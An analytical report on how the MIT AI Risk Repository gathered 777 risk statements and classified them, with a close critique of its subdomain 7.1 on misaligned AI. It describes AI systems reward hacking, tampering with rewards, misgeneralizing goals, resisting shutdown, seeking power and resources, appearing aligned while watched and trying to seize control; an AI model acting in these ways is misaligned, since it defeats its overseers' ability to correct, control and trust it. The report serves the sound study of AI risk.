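# How the MIT AI Risk Repository was built and how it classified risks from misaligned AI

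## How the team found its sources and extracted 777 risk statements

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of the risks that researchers, companies and public bodies have attributed to artificial intelligence. Ten authors led by Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released it on 14 August 2024. Its core is a spreadsheet called the AI Risk Database, whose 777 rows the team copied from existing lists of AI risks. Each row is a risk statement, which is a category or subcategory of risk as named and described in the document that proposed it. Two taxonomies sort the rows, one by what causes the risk and the other by the kind of hazard or harm. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) offered the repository as a "common frame of reference" and planned to keep adding to it.

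By then the field had many lists of AI risks but no agreed vocabulary. Slattery complained in MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* that people discuss these risks "in fragmented ways". *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, borrows a term for this problem from psychology, "jingle-jangle fallacies". A jingle fallacy is using one name for different things, and a jangle fallacy is using different names for the same thing. In the paper's example, some lists use "privacy" to mean that a model may leak personal details from its training data, while others use it to mean that governments may use AI to watch people. A company that ticks off "privacy" on its checklist may have dealt with only one of these risks.

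Most earlier attempts to combine the lists of AI risks were narrative reviews, in which reviewers choose what to read. Slattery and colleagues cite two systematic exceptions, one covering only generative AI and the other only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. The AGI review drew on 16 articles and identified six categories of risk, according to the AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). Slattery and colleagues set out to cover AI in general, and hoped that regulators, auditors, companies and academics would all use their work.

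The ten authors came from MIT, the University of Queensland, KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks. The team declared that two of them worked for Harmony Intelligence and said this had not influenced the results. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for the work.

Following the Society for Risk Analysis, the team defined an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. This definition includes occurrences that are unlikely or have never been observed. The database does not record how likely or severe each risk is.

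The other term, misalignment, refers to an AI system acting on goals that conflict with those of its designers, its users or people in general. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes alignment as aiming to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Reward hacking is a standard way for a system to become misaligned. A system that learns by maximising a score finds a way to raise the score without doing the job its designers wanted. In the Repository, statements about misaligned systems belong to subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", one of 23 subdomains in the 2024 version.

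### The search and its rules

The team registered its protocol in April 2024 on the Open Science Framework, a public archive where researchers can lodge their plans in advance. On 4 April it searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers: arXiv, SSRN, Research Square, medRxiv, TechRxiv, bioRxiv and ChemRxiv. The search string had three parts, and a record had to match all of them in its title, abstract or keywords:

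- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI";
- "framework", "review" or any word beginning with "taxonom";
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

The search was also limited to English. Slattery and colleagues list "overview" among their search terms, but their published search string doesn't include it. They found *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a much-cited preprint that covers misaligned systems at length, through an expert instead.

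The team included only documents that mainly presented a new framework, taxonomy or other structured classification of AI risks, and the risks had to occur across several places and industries. It excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and editorials because pilot searches suggested that they would add many records but few relevant ones. It also excluded documents about a single sector or a very specific tool, such as the image generator DALL-E. Because the team wanted to take each risk from its original source, it dropped papers that only discussed other people's classifications.

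The team added two exclusions after registration, saying they would keep only the most relevant documents. The first excluded documents that focus on a single category of risk, such as work devoted solely to types of unfair decision-making. The second excluded documents about the sources of risk at a high level of abstraction, or about the process of assessing risk. Registration is meant to stop researchers from adjusting the rules after seeing which documents qualify, so late additions weaken that protection, even when researchers disclose them, as the team did here.

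### Screening with a program that ranks the records

The databases returned 13,171 records. Two authors screened them with ASReview, an open-source program that uses active learning. The reader labels some records as relevant or irrelevant, and a statistical model learns from the labels which features predict relevance. The program ranks the unread records and shows the reader the top one. After the reader labels it, the model updates the ranking. If this works, the relevant papers come up early and the reader can stop before screening most of the records.

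Before screening began, the two screeners independently judged the same 23 randomly selected articles and agreed on 21 (91%). They then labelled 264 random records to give the model its first training data. That number is consistent with each screener labelling 1% of the records to be screened.

Everything now depends on when to stop. The team followed the SAFE procedure, a published set of stopping rules by Boetje and van de Schoot, which asks screeners to continue until four conditions hold:

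1. They have come across, and marked as relevant, every one of a few key papers known in advance.
2. They have screened at least twice as many records as they expect to be relevant in the whole set.
3. They have screened more than 10% of the set.
4. The last 50 records have contained nothing relevant.

The aim is to find 95% of the relevant records in the set.

Three of the conditions held, but the first did not, because only three of the team's four key papers had appeared. The fourth was several thousand places further down the ranking. Slattery and colleagues attribute this to a bug in the model. The first model was also simple. It represented each record by its words, giving rare words more weight (a scheme called TF-IDF), and combined them with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Even without a bug, such a model can rank a relevant paper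 low if its vocabulary is unusual, and SAFE prescribes a change of model for this sort of reason.

The replacement used sBERT, which turns a text into a list of numbers meant to reflect its meaning, and a small neural network trained on the labels gathered so far. Both screeners found the missing paper within the first two records. They continued until they had read another 50 in a row without finding a relevant paper. They then used a newly trained model of the first kind to recheck records they had rejected, stopping after 50 in a row without changing a decision.

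The safeguard worked in the one case where anyone could check it. But one in four of the known papers had been thousands of places further down the ranking than the screeners had read, and they noticed only because they already knew to look for it. There is weaker evidence that the screening caught relevant papers not already on a list, because it rests on the screeners finding 50 irrelevant records in a row under each model.

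The agreement figures are also based on little evidence. Only 21 of the 13,171 database records ended up in the Repository, so a random sample of 23 would contain few or no relevant papers, and two screeners who reject nearly every record will agree on most of them. At the next stage, one author read the full texts and a second read 10% of them, with 100% agreement. The team assessed 91 full texts in all, so that figure is based on about nine documents.

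### From 17,288 records to 43 documents

After the database search, the team checked the references of each document it had included and the later works that cited it. It also sent the preliminary list of documents to the people who wrote them and to other experts, and asked what was missing. One team member screened everything found through the citations and the experts' suggestions.

| Stage | Number |
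| --- | --- |
| Records from Scopus and the preprint servers | 13,171 |
| Records from citation searching and experts | 4,192 |
| Unique records in total | 17,288 |
| Records screened | 7,945 |
| Records never read | 9,343 |
| Full texts assessed | 91 |
| Documents included | 43 |

The stopping rule left 9,343 of the 13,171 records from the database search unread, or 71%. The unread share of all records is lower, at 54%, because the rule applied only to the database search. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) started with a pool of 1,781 documents and kept 86, after three researchers each screened titles and abstracts independently. That kind of screening takes more work when a broad search string returns more records.

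Of the 43 documents, 21 came from the database search, 13 from citation searching and 9 from experts. More than half therefore came from outside the part of the search that anyone could rerun from the string, so the Repository depends a good deal on who cites whom and which experts the team asked. The 95% target applies only to relevant records among those the databases returned, so it doesn't cover papers that the string missed. One document from the citation searching is Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of ways in which AI could become dangerous, which the team used as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

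The 2024 paper lists 43 documents, made up of 18 preprints, 15 journal articles, 6 conference papers and 4 reports. All but four date from after 2020. University researchers are the first authors of 26, and Google DeepMind researchers are the first authors of five. None has a first author from OpenAI or Anthropic, though staff of both companies co-wrote one of the DeepMind papers. Among the documents that name a type of AI, ten are about large language models and two are about AGI, which writers on misalignment had traditionally assumed in their worst-case scenarios. Most of the documents are narrative reviews that barely describe their method, and most never define "risk".

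The team found nothing it could classify in two of the 43 documents. One is an article on the benefits and concerns of AI. The other is a summary report from the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore on a classification model for credit risk. From the title alone, it seems the rule against very specific tools should have excluded this report. The 2024 percentages of documents that mention a given risk are therefore calculated from 41 documents.

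### Copying out the risks

Five authors extracted the data into a template spreadsheet with columns for the document's title, abstract, author, year and outlet, the name and description of each risk category and subcategory, and the page number. They tested the template on randomly chosen articles over several rounds, both to refine it and to make sure they extracted data consistently. Each then worked alone, and they resolved doubtful cases in regular meetings.

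The team's main rule was to keep each source's own categories and wording. Slattery and colleagues took this rule from grounded theory, a social science tradition in which researchers draw their concepts from the material rather than impose them. A typical pair of entries, from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, has a broad category for information hazards and a subcategory for compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information. The public spreadsheet, which Slattery and colleagues dated June 2024, has separate tabs for the database, the included documents and the documents still under consideration. Readers can use the page numbers to trace any row back to its source.

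Because the database stays faithful to its sources, anything vague in a source stays vague in the database. For example, one source lists "Governance - Regulation" as a category without explaining how regulation is a risk. The database also doesn't separate causes from outcomes, as the team acknowledges, so a badly trained system and the injury it causes can both appear as risks. For misalignment, this means that reward hacking, a fault in training, can appear beside resistance to being shut down, which is something a misaligned system might do.

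Because of the wording rule, some of the 777 rows overlap, although MIT Sloan called them "777 different risks". Three of the 43 documents are successive taxonomies by Weidinger's group, and each has its own rows, even though Slattery and colleagues describe some of the risks in them as near-identical. An author who splits a risk into several parts also produces more rows than one who lists it under a single heading. The count therefore measures how often authors listed risks and how finely they divided them. The same is true of the later database, which had grown to 1,725 rows by the time of the journal version.

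### A survey of one subject among the sources

The alignment survey by Ji and colleagues is a borderline case under the rule against single-category work. The team classified its contents into one of the seven domains and three of the 23 subdomains, while the median document covered seven subdomains. Only one other document, a paper on the ethics of ChatGPT, stayed within a single domain.

On a plain reading of the rule, the team should have excluded the alignment survey. Researchers divide misalignment into several problems, including reward hacking, the pursuit of power and the concealment of a system's real objectives, and one could count these as several categories of risk. But a survey of unfair decision-making, the team's own example of what to leave out, divides its subject in the same way. In the team's defence, the domains did not exist during screening, so nobody could have used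 them to measure breadth. The ChatGPT paper also suggests that the number of domains a document covers is a poor guide to its intended scope.

Whether a source uses the word "alignment" does not settle the matter. Another included survey, by Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, has "alignment" in its title but covers six of the seven domains, because it uses the word to mean trustworthiness in general. Assuming that the word means the same thing in every source on the Repository's list would be a jingle fallacy.

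The second late exclusion, for "high" abstraction, seems just as flexible. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* is among the 43, and it was one of the four key papers the team used to decide when screening could stop, though it may be concrete enough to be allowed under the rule. Later additions depart further from the single-category rule. The AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) include a review of AGI safety research, a review of the misuse of generative AI and a paper on harm to nonhuman animals.

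The team found the alignment survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), through citation searching, where one person screened the records. Yet a version of its abstract contains "AI", "risks" and "review", which ought to satisfy the search string. The abstract may have read differently in April 2024, the servers' search engines may have missed the paper, or it may have been one of the 9,343 records that nobody read.

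The exception for the alignment survey hardly changes the share of documents that mention misalignment. Slattery and colleagues found subdomain 7.1 in 46% of documents (19 of 41). Their description of 7.1 cites the alignment survey, and without it the figure would be 18 of 40, or 45%. The exception could affect the share of rows more, because a specialist survey divides its subject more finely than a general catalogue does, and each piece can become a row. It affects comparisons between subdomains most, because the team rejected some documents at the full-text stage for covering a single category of risk. If that rule excluded all of a topic's specialist surveys, only general catalogues cover that topic, while misalignment also has a specialist survey.

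Even so, the 2024 database contains little specialist work on misalignment. The team did not add the AGI safety review until that December, although it had been available since 2018. Most of the first version's material on misaligned goals comes from broad lists of AI risks that cover the topic in a heading and a few sentences.

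## How the two taxonomies were built and where category 7.1 came from

Slattery and colleagues developed categories for the 777 headings and short descriptions using best-fit framework synthesis, which combines an existing classification with categories built from the headings and descriptions themselves. Building categories only from these would have been slow, and an existing classification used unchanged would not have fit many of them.

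Health researchers at the University of Sheffield devised the method for reviews of qualitative studies. Carroll, Booth and Cooper (2011), in *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis*, tried it on 20 studies of people's attitudes to taking aspirin, vitamins and other agents that might prevent bowel cancer. They started from a published model of women's attitudes to vitamins and minerals in a low-income South American country. The model was close enough to their topic, though not an exact match. They sorted the studies' findings under the model's 14 themes and added new themes for findings that didn't fit, which concerned age, gender and the physical properties of the pills. They found very little on cost and access, perhaps because most of the studies came from richer countries.

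As Slattery and colleagues applied it, the method has five steps:

1. Choose a published framework close to the subject.
2. Sort a batch of the data into its categories.
3. Look for common themes in whatever doesn't fit.
4. Add, rename, merge or split categories to make room for those themes.
5. Repeat with more data until everything relevant has a place.

The method is quick because reviewers have to interpret only the data that the starting framework doesn't cover. Dixon-Woods (2011), in *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, thought it might be especially suitable for urgent policy questions, where reviewers must balance a fuller synthesis against a quick answer. The drawback, which Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, is that the starting framework becomes a "lens" through which reviewers see everything else. They tried to limit the distortion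 by coding each statement on its exact wording, without guessing what its author meant. This stops coders from reading too much into a statement, but it doesn't change which categories they can choose from.

The method's inventors had already found ways to reduce the starting framework's influence. For a review of employees' views on giving up smoking, Carroll, Booth and colleagues (2013), in *"Best fit" framework synthesis*, found five suitable models and combined them all, because choosing one would have been arbitrary and made the result more limited. They also defined every theme before coding, because they had learned that reviewers otherwise interpret the same label differently, and two reviewers coded all the studies independently. Slattery's team used one starting framework for each taxonomy and took both from its 43 documents, whereas the Sheffield researchers searched for models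 separately from the studies they were reviewing. The 777 statements therefore included the starting frameworks' own categories, which were bound to fit those frameworks.

### Why one taxonomy wasn't enough

Slattery and colleagues found two kinds of classification among their sources. Some describe how, when or why a risk arises, and others list particular hazards and harms without exploring their causes. The team could not merge the two, so they built a Causal Taxonomy and a Domain Taxonomy and coded the statements with both. An auditor who knows only that a risk arises "by mistake, before deployment" can't tell whether to look for a biased hiring tool or a system that resists being shut down. A heading such as "bias" doesn't show whether someone designed the system to discriminate or trained it on incomplete data.

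### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

For causes, the team began with a grid by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the preprint of the work that the team cites as 2016, wanted to classify how an AI system comes to be dangerous. The team chose it because it was simple, comprehensive, adequately defined and much cited, with 116 citations. The grid has eight cells, lettered a to h:

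| When the system becomes dangerous | On purpose | By mistake | Through its environment | Independently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before deployment | a. A military builds an autonomous weapon | c. Designers give a system goals misaligned with human values | e. Someone runs an AI found in a signal from space | g. A self-improving system starts to pursue its own goals |
| After deployment | b. A hacker reverses a medical system's goal, so that it maximises cancer cases | d. A system misunderstands a spoken command | f. A cosmic ray flips a bit that kept the system friendly | h. A system passes every test for years, then tries to take over |

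Misaligned goals have no cell of their own. They are an explicit example under c, and d includes them as a fault that nobody noticed before release. In g and h, the system arrives at them by itself. Yampolskiy acknowledged that most of the problems he listed could go in several cells, and that the line between before and after deployment is "very blurry" for systems that improve themselves. He also considered deliberately malevolent design a more important problem than misalignment. The overlap makes sense in a classification of causes, since misalignment can come about in several ways. But it means the team could use the grid to describe how a given case of misalignment arises, not to get a category for it.

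### From eight pathways to three variables

To code statements with the grid, the team first split it into three variables. Cause could be internal to the AI system, external to it, both, or unclear. Intent could be intentional, unintentional, both, environmental, or unclear. Timing could be before deployment, after deployment, both, or unclear. This allowed 80 combinations, compared with the grid's eight cells.

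In round one, three authors coded a set of statements and couldn't tell how much the variable Cause covered, because the cause of a risk seems to include whether it was intended and when it happened. In practice they had been recording who or what was acting, so they renamed the variable Actor and gave it levels for AI and humans. They also wanted to separate statements that leave the actor unclear from statements about some other actor, such as the aliens in one source. They moved "environmental" from Intent to Actor, because coders had only used it to mean that nobody was acting. They also replaced "unclear" with "ambiguous", because using "unclear" alongside "unintentional" made coding errors more likely.

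In round two, two coders cut every variable to two main levels and an Other, after finding that most clearly worded statements needed only the two. This undid part of round one, since Other now covered both unclear and unusual cases. It also hides a difference that matters for misalignment, because a source that explains how a risk develops both before and after deployment gets the same Timing code as a source that never mentions timing.

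In round three, four experts and potential users reviewed the taxonomy. One objected that "actor" blurs the line between AI agents and AI tools, since people use guns to kill but a gun is not an actor, so the team renamed Actor to Entity. Another asked for ratings of severity and probability, which the team left for future work. Two coders also pointed out that the definitions of intent lacked detail. The team had originally defined an intentional risk as one that occurs through "intentional action", which is circular, and rewrote the definition in terms of goals and expectations.

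The three variables, in the wording of the 2026 version, come to this:

| Variable | Main levels | Other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | **Human** or **AI**, depending on whose decision or action causes the risk | The risk comes from the interaction of humans and AI, or the source leaves the cause unclear |
| Intent | **Intentional** if the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, **Unintentional** if it is an unexpected one | The source doesn't make the intent clear |
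| Timing | **Pre-deployment** or **Post-deployment**, depending on when the risk occurs | The risk spans both stages, or the source gives no clear time |

Slattery and colleagues describe three iterations of coding, but by their own account they coded statements in only two. The third iteration produced the new definitions of intent, and the team does not report testing them before declaring the taxonomy complete. A test would have been useful, because misalignment is hard to classify under the new definitions.

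Slattery and colleagues judge intent by the goal of whichever entity causes the risk. Suppose a system learns to seek power, which its developers neither wanted nor expected. The risk is unintentional from the developers' side, but if seeking power is the system's own goal, a coder who picks AI as the Entity should also pick Intentional. This reverses the team's first translation of the grid, which marked everything under "independently" as unintentional. That translation already fit cell h poorly, because a system that hides its plans for years is acting deliberately.

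The meaning of timing also changed. Yampolskiy recorded when a system acquires its dangerous properties, whereas the Repository records when the risk occurs. A system that picks up a bad goal in training and first does damage in use would be pre-deployment under Yampolskiy's reading and post-deployment under the Repository's. The Repository team's examples don't settle which reading applies. Its pre-deployment example, bad code that makes a model vulnerable, is about acquiring a weakness, while its post-deployment example, the use of AI to create bioweapons, is about doing harm. A coder therefore has to rely on whichever moment the source emphasises.

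### Six areas with no place for misaligned goals

For the Domain Taxonomy the team began with Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, the work of a group at DeepMind. The group had held workshops to anticipate risks from language models, then searched the literature for gaps. Slattery and colleagues picked its taxonomy because it was among the most cited and most comprehensive in their collection, and because the group had revised it over several publications. Its six areas correspond closely to the Repository's first six domains:

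| Area in the 2022 taxonomy | Example | Domain in the Repository |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | A model repeats social stereotypes | 1. Discrimination & toxicity |
| Information hazards | A model leaks private data | 2. Privacy & security |
| Misinformation harms | A model gives false medical advice | 3. Misinformation |
| Malicious uses | Criminals write scams with a model | 4. Malicious actors & misuse |
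| Human-computer interaction harms | Users rely too much on a model that seems human | 5. Human-computer interaction |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | A model undercuts creative workers | 6. Socioeconomic & environmental harms |
| None | | 7. AI system safety, failures & limitations |

Misaligned goals are missing from the left-hand column because Weidinger and colleagues limited themselves to the language models of the day and referred readers elsewhere for the safety of AGI and superintelligence. They did include speculative risks. Of the 20 risks in the Repository team's summary of the taxonomy, ten are "anticipated", meaning that nobody had yet observed them in language models. The group's longer report a year earlier, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), explicitly excluded any risk that depends on superintelligence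 or on capabilities they expected to be several years away.

The 2022 taxonomy does not cover AI systems with goals of their own. It comes closest when it lists the risk that human-like conversation gives more opportunities to deceive or manipulate users, and when it briefly remarks that users' false beliefs may pose "downstream AI safety risks". The Repository team likewise found nothing belonging to 7.1 in the 2021 or 2022 taxonomy, but it did find something in the same group's 2023 taxonomy. Starting from the 2023 taxonomy would have given the team at least some material on misaligned goals.

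### How 7.1 appeared and then split

Alexander Saeri, one of the ten authors, did all the coding in the next three rounds. At first he compared each statement with the DeepMind group's published descriptions. For example, he used the 2022 paper's account of misinformation to decide whether a statement was about false information.

| Stage | Statements coded | Subcategories afterwards | Misaligned goals |
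| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting framework | – | 20 | No place |
| Round one | 100 | 24 | 7.1 created |
| Round two | 100 | 22 | 7.1 unchanged |
| Round three | 577 | 23 | 7.2 split off from 7.1 |

After the first 100 statements, Saeri and Slattery discussed the ones that didn't fit the existing categories. Most commonly, these were about the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, or about attacks on them. The two added a seventh category, then titled "AI system capability & safety". Its first entry was 7.1, which already had its present title. The other four were lack of capability or robustness, lack of transparency, AI sentience and rights, and lethal autonomous weapons. Slattery and colleagues don't say which statements led to 7.1, or how many there were.

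In round two, Saeri coded another 100 statements and rechecked the first batch. The team then broadened several labels to cover more than text from language models, and gave domain 7 its present title. Slattery and colleagues describe AI welfare and rights as an addition in this round, although their table for the previous round already includes "AI sentience and rights". The team also removed lethal autonomous weapons from domain 7 without explanation. They probably moved them to the subdomain on cyberattacks and weapons, where the final description mentions them.

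Saeri coded the remaining 577 statements in round three and presented the result to all his co-authors. Their feedback led the team to split 7.1, because they realised it mixed how a system behaves with what it is able to do. A system that acts against its developers' wishes is misaligned even if it isn't powerful, and a system that can persuade people or design weapons is dangerous even if it does what it is told, because someone may tell it to do harm. The team moved capabilities into a new subdomain, 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities".

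The distinction is sound, and it affects which sources count as discussing misalignment. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, is about testing models for dangerous capabilities. The Repository later coded it under 7.2 and under cyberattacks and weapons, but not under 7.1. Under the old category, it might well have counted as a source on misaligned goals. The two subdomains still overlap, since each one's final description mentions the other's subject. For example, a statement that a misaligned system might deceive its overseers describes both a behaviour and a capability.

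By the time of the split, Saeri had already coded all 777 statements, so someone had to review those in the old 7.1 and decide which to move. Appendix A of the 2024 paper documents the rounds, including Saeri's recheck of earlier codes in round two, but it doesn't describe the round-three review of 7.1. It doesn't record who reassigned the statements, by what rule, or how many moved. It also doesn't mention whether anyone reconsidered statements in other subdomains, such as the one for weapons, once a category for dangerous capabilities existed.

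The short definitions of the subdomains also date from round three. This mattered little for categories inherited from the DeepMind group, because Saeri had the group's published descriptions from the start. Category 7.1 had no such description. The team refers to coding "criteria" in round two, but the appendix includes none for 7.1, and Saeri may have had little more than the label to go on. The team then wrote each subdomain's detailed description from the statements already coded to it. The description of 7.1 therefore partly reflects Saeri's earlier decisions and can't serve as an independent check on them.

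### What the starting point made easy

The language-model taxonomy saved the team a lot of work. When the team coded its risks with the finished categories, they fell into 13 of the 23 subdomains, which therefore had a precedent in the 2022 paper. Some overlap was inevitable, since the DeepMind group's own risks were among the statements. The team had to work out the other ten subdomains from the risks that the earlier taxonomy did not cover. Those ten include security attacks, competition between developers, failures of governance and everything in domain 7.

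The method filled a gap in the starting framework, as intended, and the taxonomy had a place for misaligned goals after 100 of the 777 statements. The starting framework still affected how finely the taxonomy divides each subject. Discrimination and toxic content have three subdomains, derived from four in the starting framework. Misaligned goals have only one, although alignment researchers divide that subject too. If the team had started from an alignment taxonomy, the proportions might well have been reversed. The sources' brief treatment of misalignment may not justify finer categories, but Slattery and colleagues report no test of this, such as rebuilding the taxonomy from a different starting point.

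The 2013 smoking review suggests an easy remedy. Before coding began, the team could have combined the language-model taxonomy with *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which was already in the collection. Saeri would then have had a published description of misalignment to code against from the first statement.

Because Domain 7 was created for risks that did not fit the six areas, it groups misaligned goals with unreliable software, opaque decisions and the welfare of AI systems. The team argued that welfare belonged there because "safety" can also mean the safety of AI from humans. In the 2026 version, which added a subdomain for risks from interacting AI systems, the domain accounted for 26% of the risks and appeared in 78% of the documents. Misalignment is only one of its six subdomains, so the Repository's figures for "AI system safety" are a poor guide to how much its sources discuss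 misalignment.

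## How statements about misaligned goals were assigned to 7.1

Each statement in the AI Risk Database can have four codes: a subdomain from the Domain Taxonomy, and an Entity, an Intent and a Timing from the Causal Taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues give three rules for choosing them:

- Code the statement as its source presents it, without inferring what the author meant.
- If it fits several subdomains, put it in the single most relevant one.
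- If a causal factor is mixed or unclear, choose Other.

In the Causal Taxonomy, a user who sees Other knows that something was mixed or unclear. AI-generated disinformation, the team's own example of a mixed statement, involves both misinformation and misuse, but in the Domain Taxonomy the coder has to pick one, and the code doesn't record the other. Slattery and colleagues don't explain how to decide which subdomain is most relevant.

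Because coders follow a source's wording, the grammatical subject of a sentence can also determine which Entity they assign. If an author writes that "the model generates" stereotypes, the Entity is AI, even if the author blames the people who built the model.

The team found too little information in 71 of the 777 statements to choose a subdomain. It gave causal codes to 668, left out 65 for lack of information and discarded 43 that did not fit its definition of risk. These add up to 776, so one statement is unaccounted for. It isn't clear how a statement with too little information for causal codes differs from one coded as Other for all three factors.

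### A definition wider than its title

The title of 7.1 refers to AI "pursuing its own goals", but the short definition is broader. It covers any AI system whose behaviour conflicts with "ethical standards or human goals or values", and gives special weight to what designers and users want. A conflict with ethical standards is therefore enough, even if the system has no goals of its own. A chatbot that writes a cruel message at its user's request would fit the definition, as would a hiring tool that discriminates against women.

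In practice the hiring tool belongs in 1.1, on unfair discrimination, because that subdomain is more relevant. 7.1 thus stays on its subject largely because of the "most relevant" rule, and its contents depend on the other subdomains as well as on its own definition.

The team's longer description of 7.1 is much closer to the title. It starts from the possibility that AI systems will rival or surpass human intelligence while having objectives that conflict with human values. It then lists technical problems that could produce such objectives, including reward hacking, reward tampering (in which a system interferes with the process that produces its score), and goal drift (in which a system's goals change over time). The harmful behaviours it describes are resisting shutdown, gathering money or energy as a means to other ends, and appearing aligned while people are watching. A coder would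 probably leave out the chatbot under this description but might include it under the short definition.

The short definition of 7.1 also still includes manipulation, deception and situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and whether anyone is monitoring it), although the team had created 7.2 to hold capabilities. The definition of 7.2 includes all three, along with self-proliferation, a system's ability to copy itself and keep itself running.

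In the 2024 definition, misaligned behaviours "may result in" a system using these capabilities. The current definition, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, has "may result from" instead, which reverses cause and effect. This could be an editing slip, but a coder who took the new wording literally could put a statement about a deceptive system in 7.1 without any evidence that the system has goals of its own.

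### Three statements and their codes

Three statements from documents in the 2024 database show how the rules worked. PromptRiskDB, an outside website, reproduces them with their source text and codes as *Goal Misgeneralization*, *Goal-related failures* and *Safety*. The site also includes rows added since 2024 and may have copying errors, so MIT's own spreadsheet is more reliable for checking any single code.

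| Statement | Subdomain | Entity | Intent | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal misgeneralization | 7.1 | AI | Intentional | Pre-deployment |
| Goal-related failures | 7.1 | AI | Other | Pre-deployment |
| Safety | 7.1 | AI | Other | Other |

**Goal misgeneralization** comes from the alignment survey by Ji and colleagues, who list it among the causes of misalignment. It occurs when a system's skills carry over from training to new situations, but the goal it learned is not the one its designers rewarded. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They add that goal misgeneralization can happen even if the designers specified the reward perfectly.

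The example belongs in subdomain 7.1 because the definition of 7.1 mentions goal misgeneralisation by name. The Entity is AI because the agent is the one acting. Intent depends on the goal of whichever entity causes the risk, which here is the agent. If the agent's goal is to reach the end of the level, running there is the expected outcome, so the risk counts as Intentional even though the designers wanted the agent to get the coin.

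The code still depends on what one takes the risk to be. Intentional fits if the risk is that the agent pursues the wrong goal, but Unintentional seems better if the risk is that nobody collects the coin, since that is a side effect of the agent's goal. Slattery and colleagues don't settle this. In their own example of an intentional risk, someone programs an AI system to deceive or to show bias, so the intention is the programmer's, not the AI system's.

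The timing code is harder to defend. In the source text, the agent pursues the wrong objective "in deployment", so a coder who follows the wording should choose Post-deployment, or Other if the role of training also counts. The coder probably recorded when the bad goal arises. The code could also be defended on the grounds that machine learning researchers often use "deployment" for any use of a trained system on new data, including a test. The Repository team uses the word for the stage when end users have the product, and in that sense the CoinRun experiment took place before deployment. But this defence requires the coder to work out what Ji and colleagues meant by the word, which the rules forbid.

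**Goal-related failures** comes from *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They describe an assistant that considers many plans, predicts the consequences of each, and carries out the one that scores best on some metric, M. Training can favour this kind of planning if doing well on M also tends to mean doing well on the training objective, O. Such planning becomes dangerous when M differs a lot from how people would judge the outcome and the assistant can also score much higher on M by getting more power, money or energy.

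The label Intentional fits this assistant better than it fits the CoinRun agent, because the assistant chooses its plan based on the consequences it predicts, and nothing in the CoinRun example suggests that the agent predicts anything. In PromptRiskDB's copy, however, the assistant's Intent is Other.

One could defend Other because Gabriel and colleagues warn that a real system may only approximate this kind of planning, and they don't specify whether the assistant foresees the harm it does to users or other people. But the statement about goal misgeneralization doesn't specify that either. The codes probably differ because the survey's phrase "actively pursues" sounds deliberate. Under the team's definition of intent, that wording doesn't justify different codes, and if either statement deserves Other, it is the one about CoinRun.

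The Timing code has the same problem as before. The assistant acquires its metric in training but fails its user when the user asks for something, so the code should be Other under the rule for mixed statements. The coder was at least consistent, since both Pre-deployment codes make sense if Timing records when the goal arises.

**Safety** comes from Thilo Hagendorff's 2024 review of the ethics of generative AI and summarises a whole research area in one paragraph. It begins with AGI and possible existential risks, and moves on to deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, self-replication and evasion of shutdown. It then covers the AI race, unforeseen capabilities, proposals to pause research, the use of language models to plan biological attacks, and misuse by malicious people.

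At least four subdomains are relevant: 7.1, 7.2, the one on cyberattacks and weapons, and the one on competition between developers. Choosing 7.1 is reasonable because the paragraph opens with risks from the systems themselves. But the database counts the biological attacks as part of a statement about misaligned goals, so anyone who filters for weapons will not find this row.

Other is the right code for Intent and Timing, because the paragraph covers both deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour and rarely specifies when the risks occur. Entity should also be Other, since both AI systems and malicious people cause the risks described, but PromptRiskDB's copy codes it as AI. The coder may have considered only the part of the paragraph that made 7.1 the most relevant subdomain, but then Intent could have been coded as Intentional, since deceiving people and seeking power are deliberate.

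### The borders with 7.2, 7.3 and 5.2

Besides 7.1, the subdomains most likely to fit a statement about misaligned goals are dangerous capabilities (7.2), lack of capability or robustness (7.3) and loss of human agency and autonomy (5.2). Three borderline rows, all added after the 2024 paper, were assigned to 7.1.

The row closest to 7.2 is about AI "autonomously acquiring external resources", replicating itself, seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. PromptRiskDB lists it as caused by AI, intentional and post-deployment. Self-replication is one of the dangerous capabilities in 7.2, but this row is about a system doing these things of its own accord. The longer description of 7.2 makes a similar distinction. A risk belongs in 7.1 if a system uses a dangerous capability for its own goals, or under malicious use if criminals or terrorists direct the system. 7.2 covers statements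 about systems having or acquiring such capabilities, regardless of how they are used.

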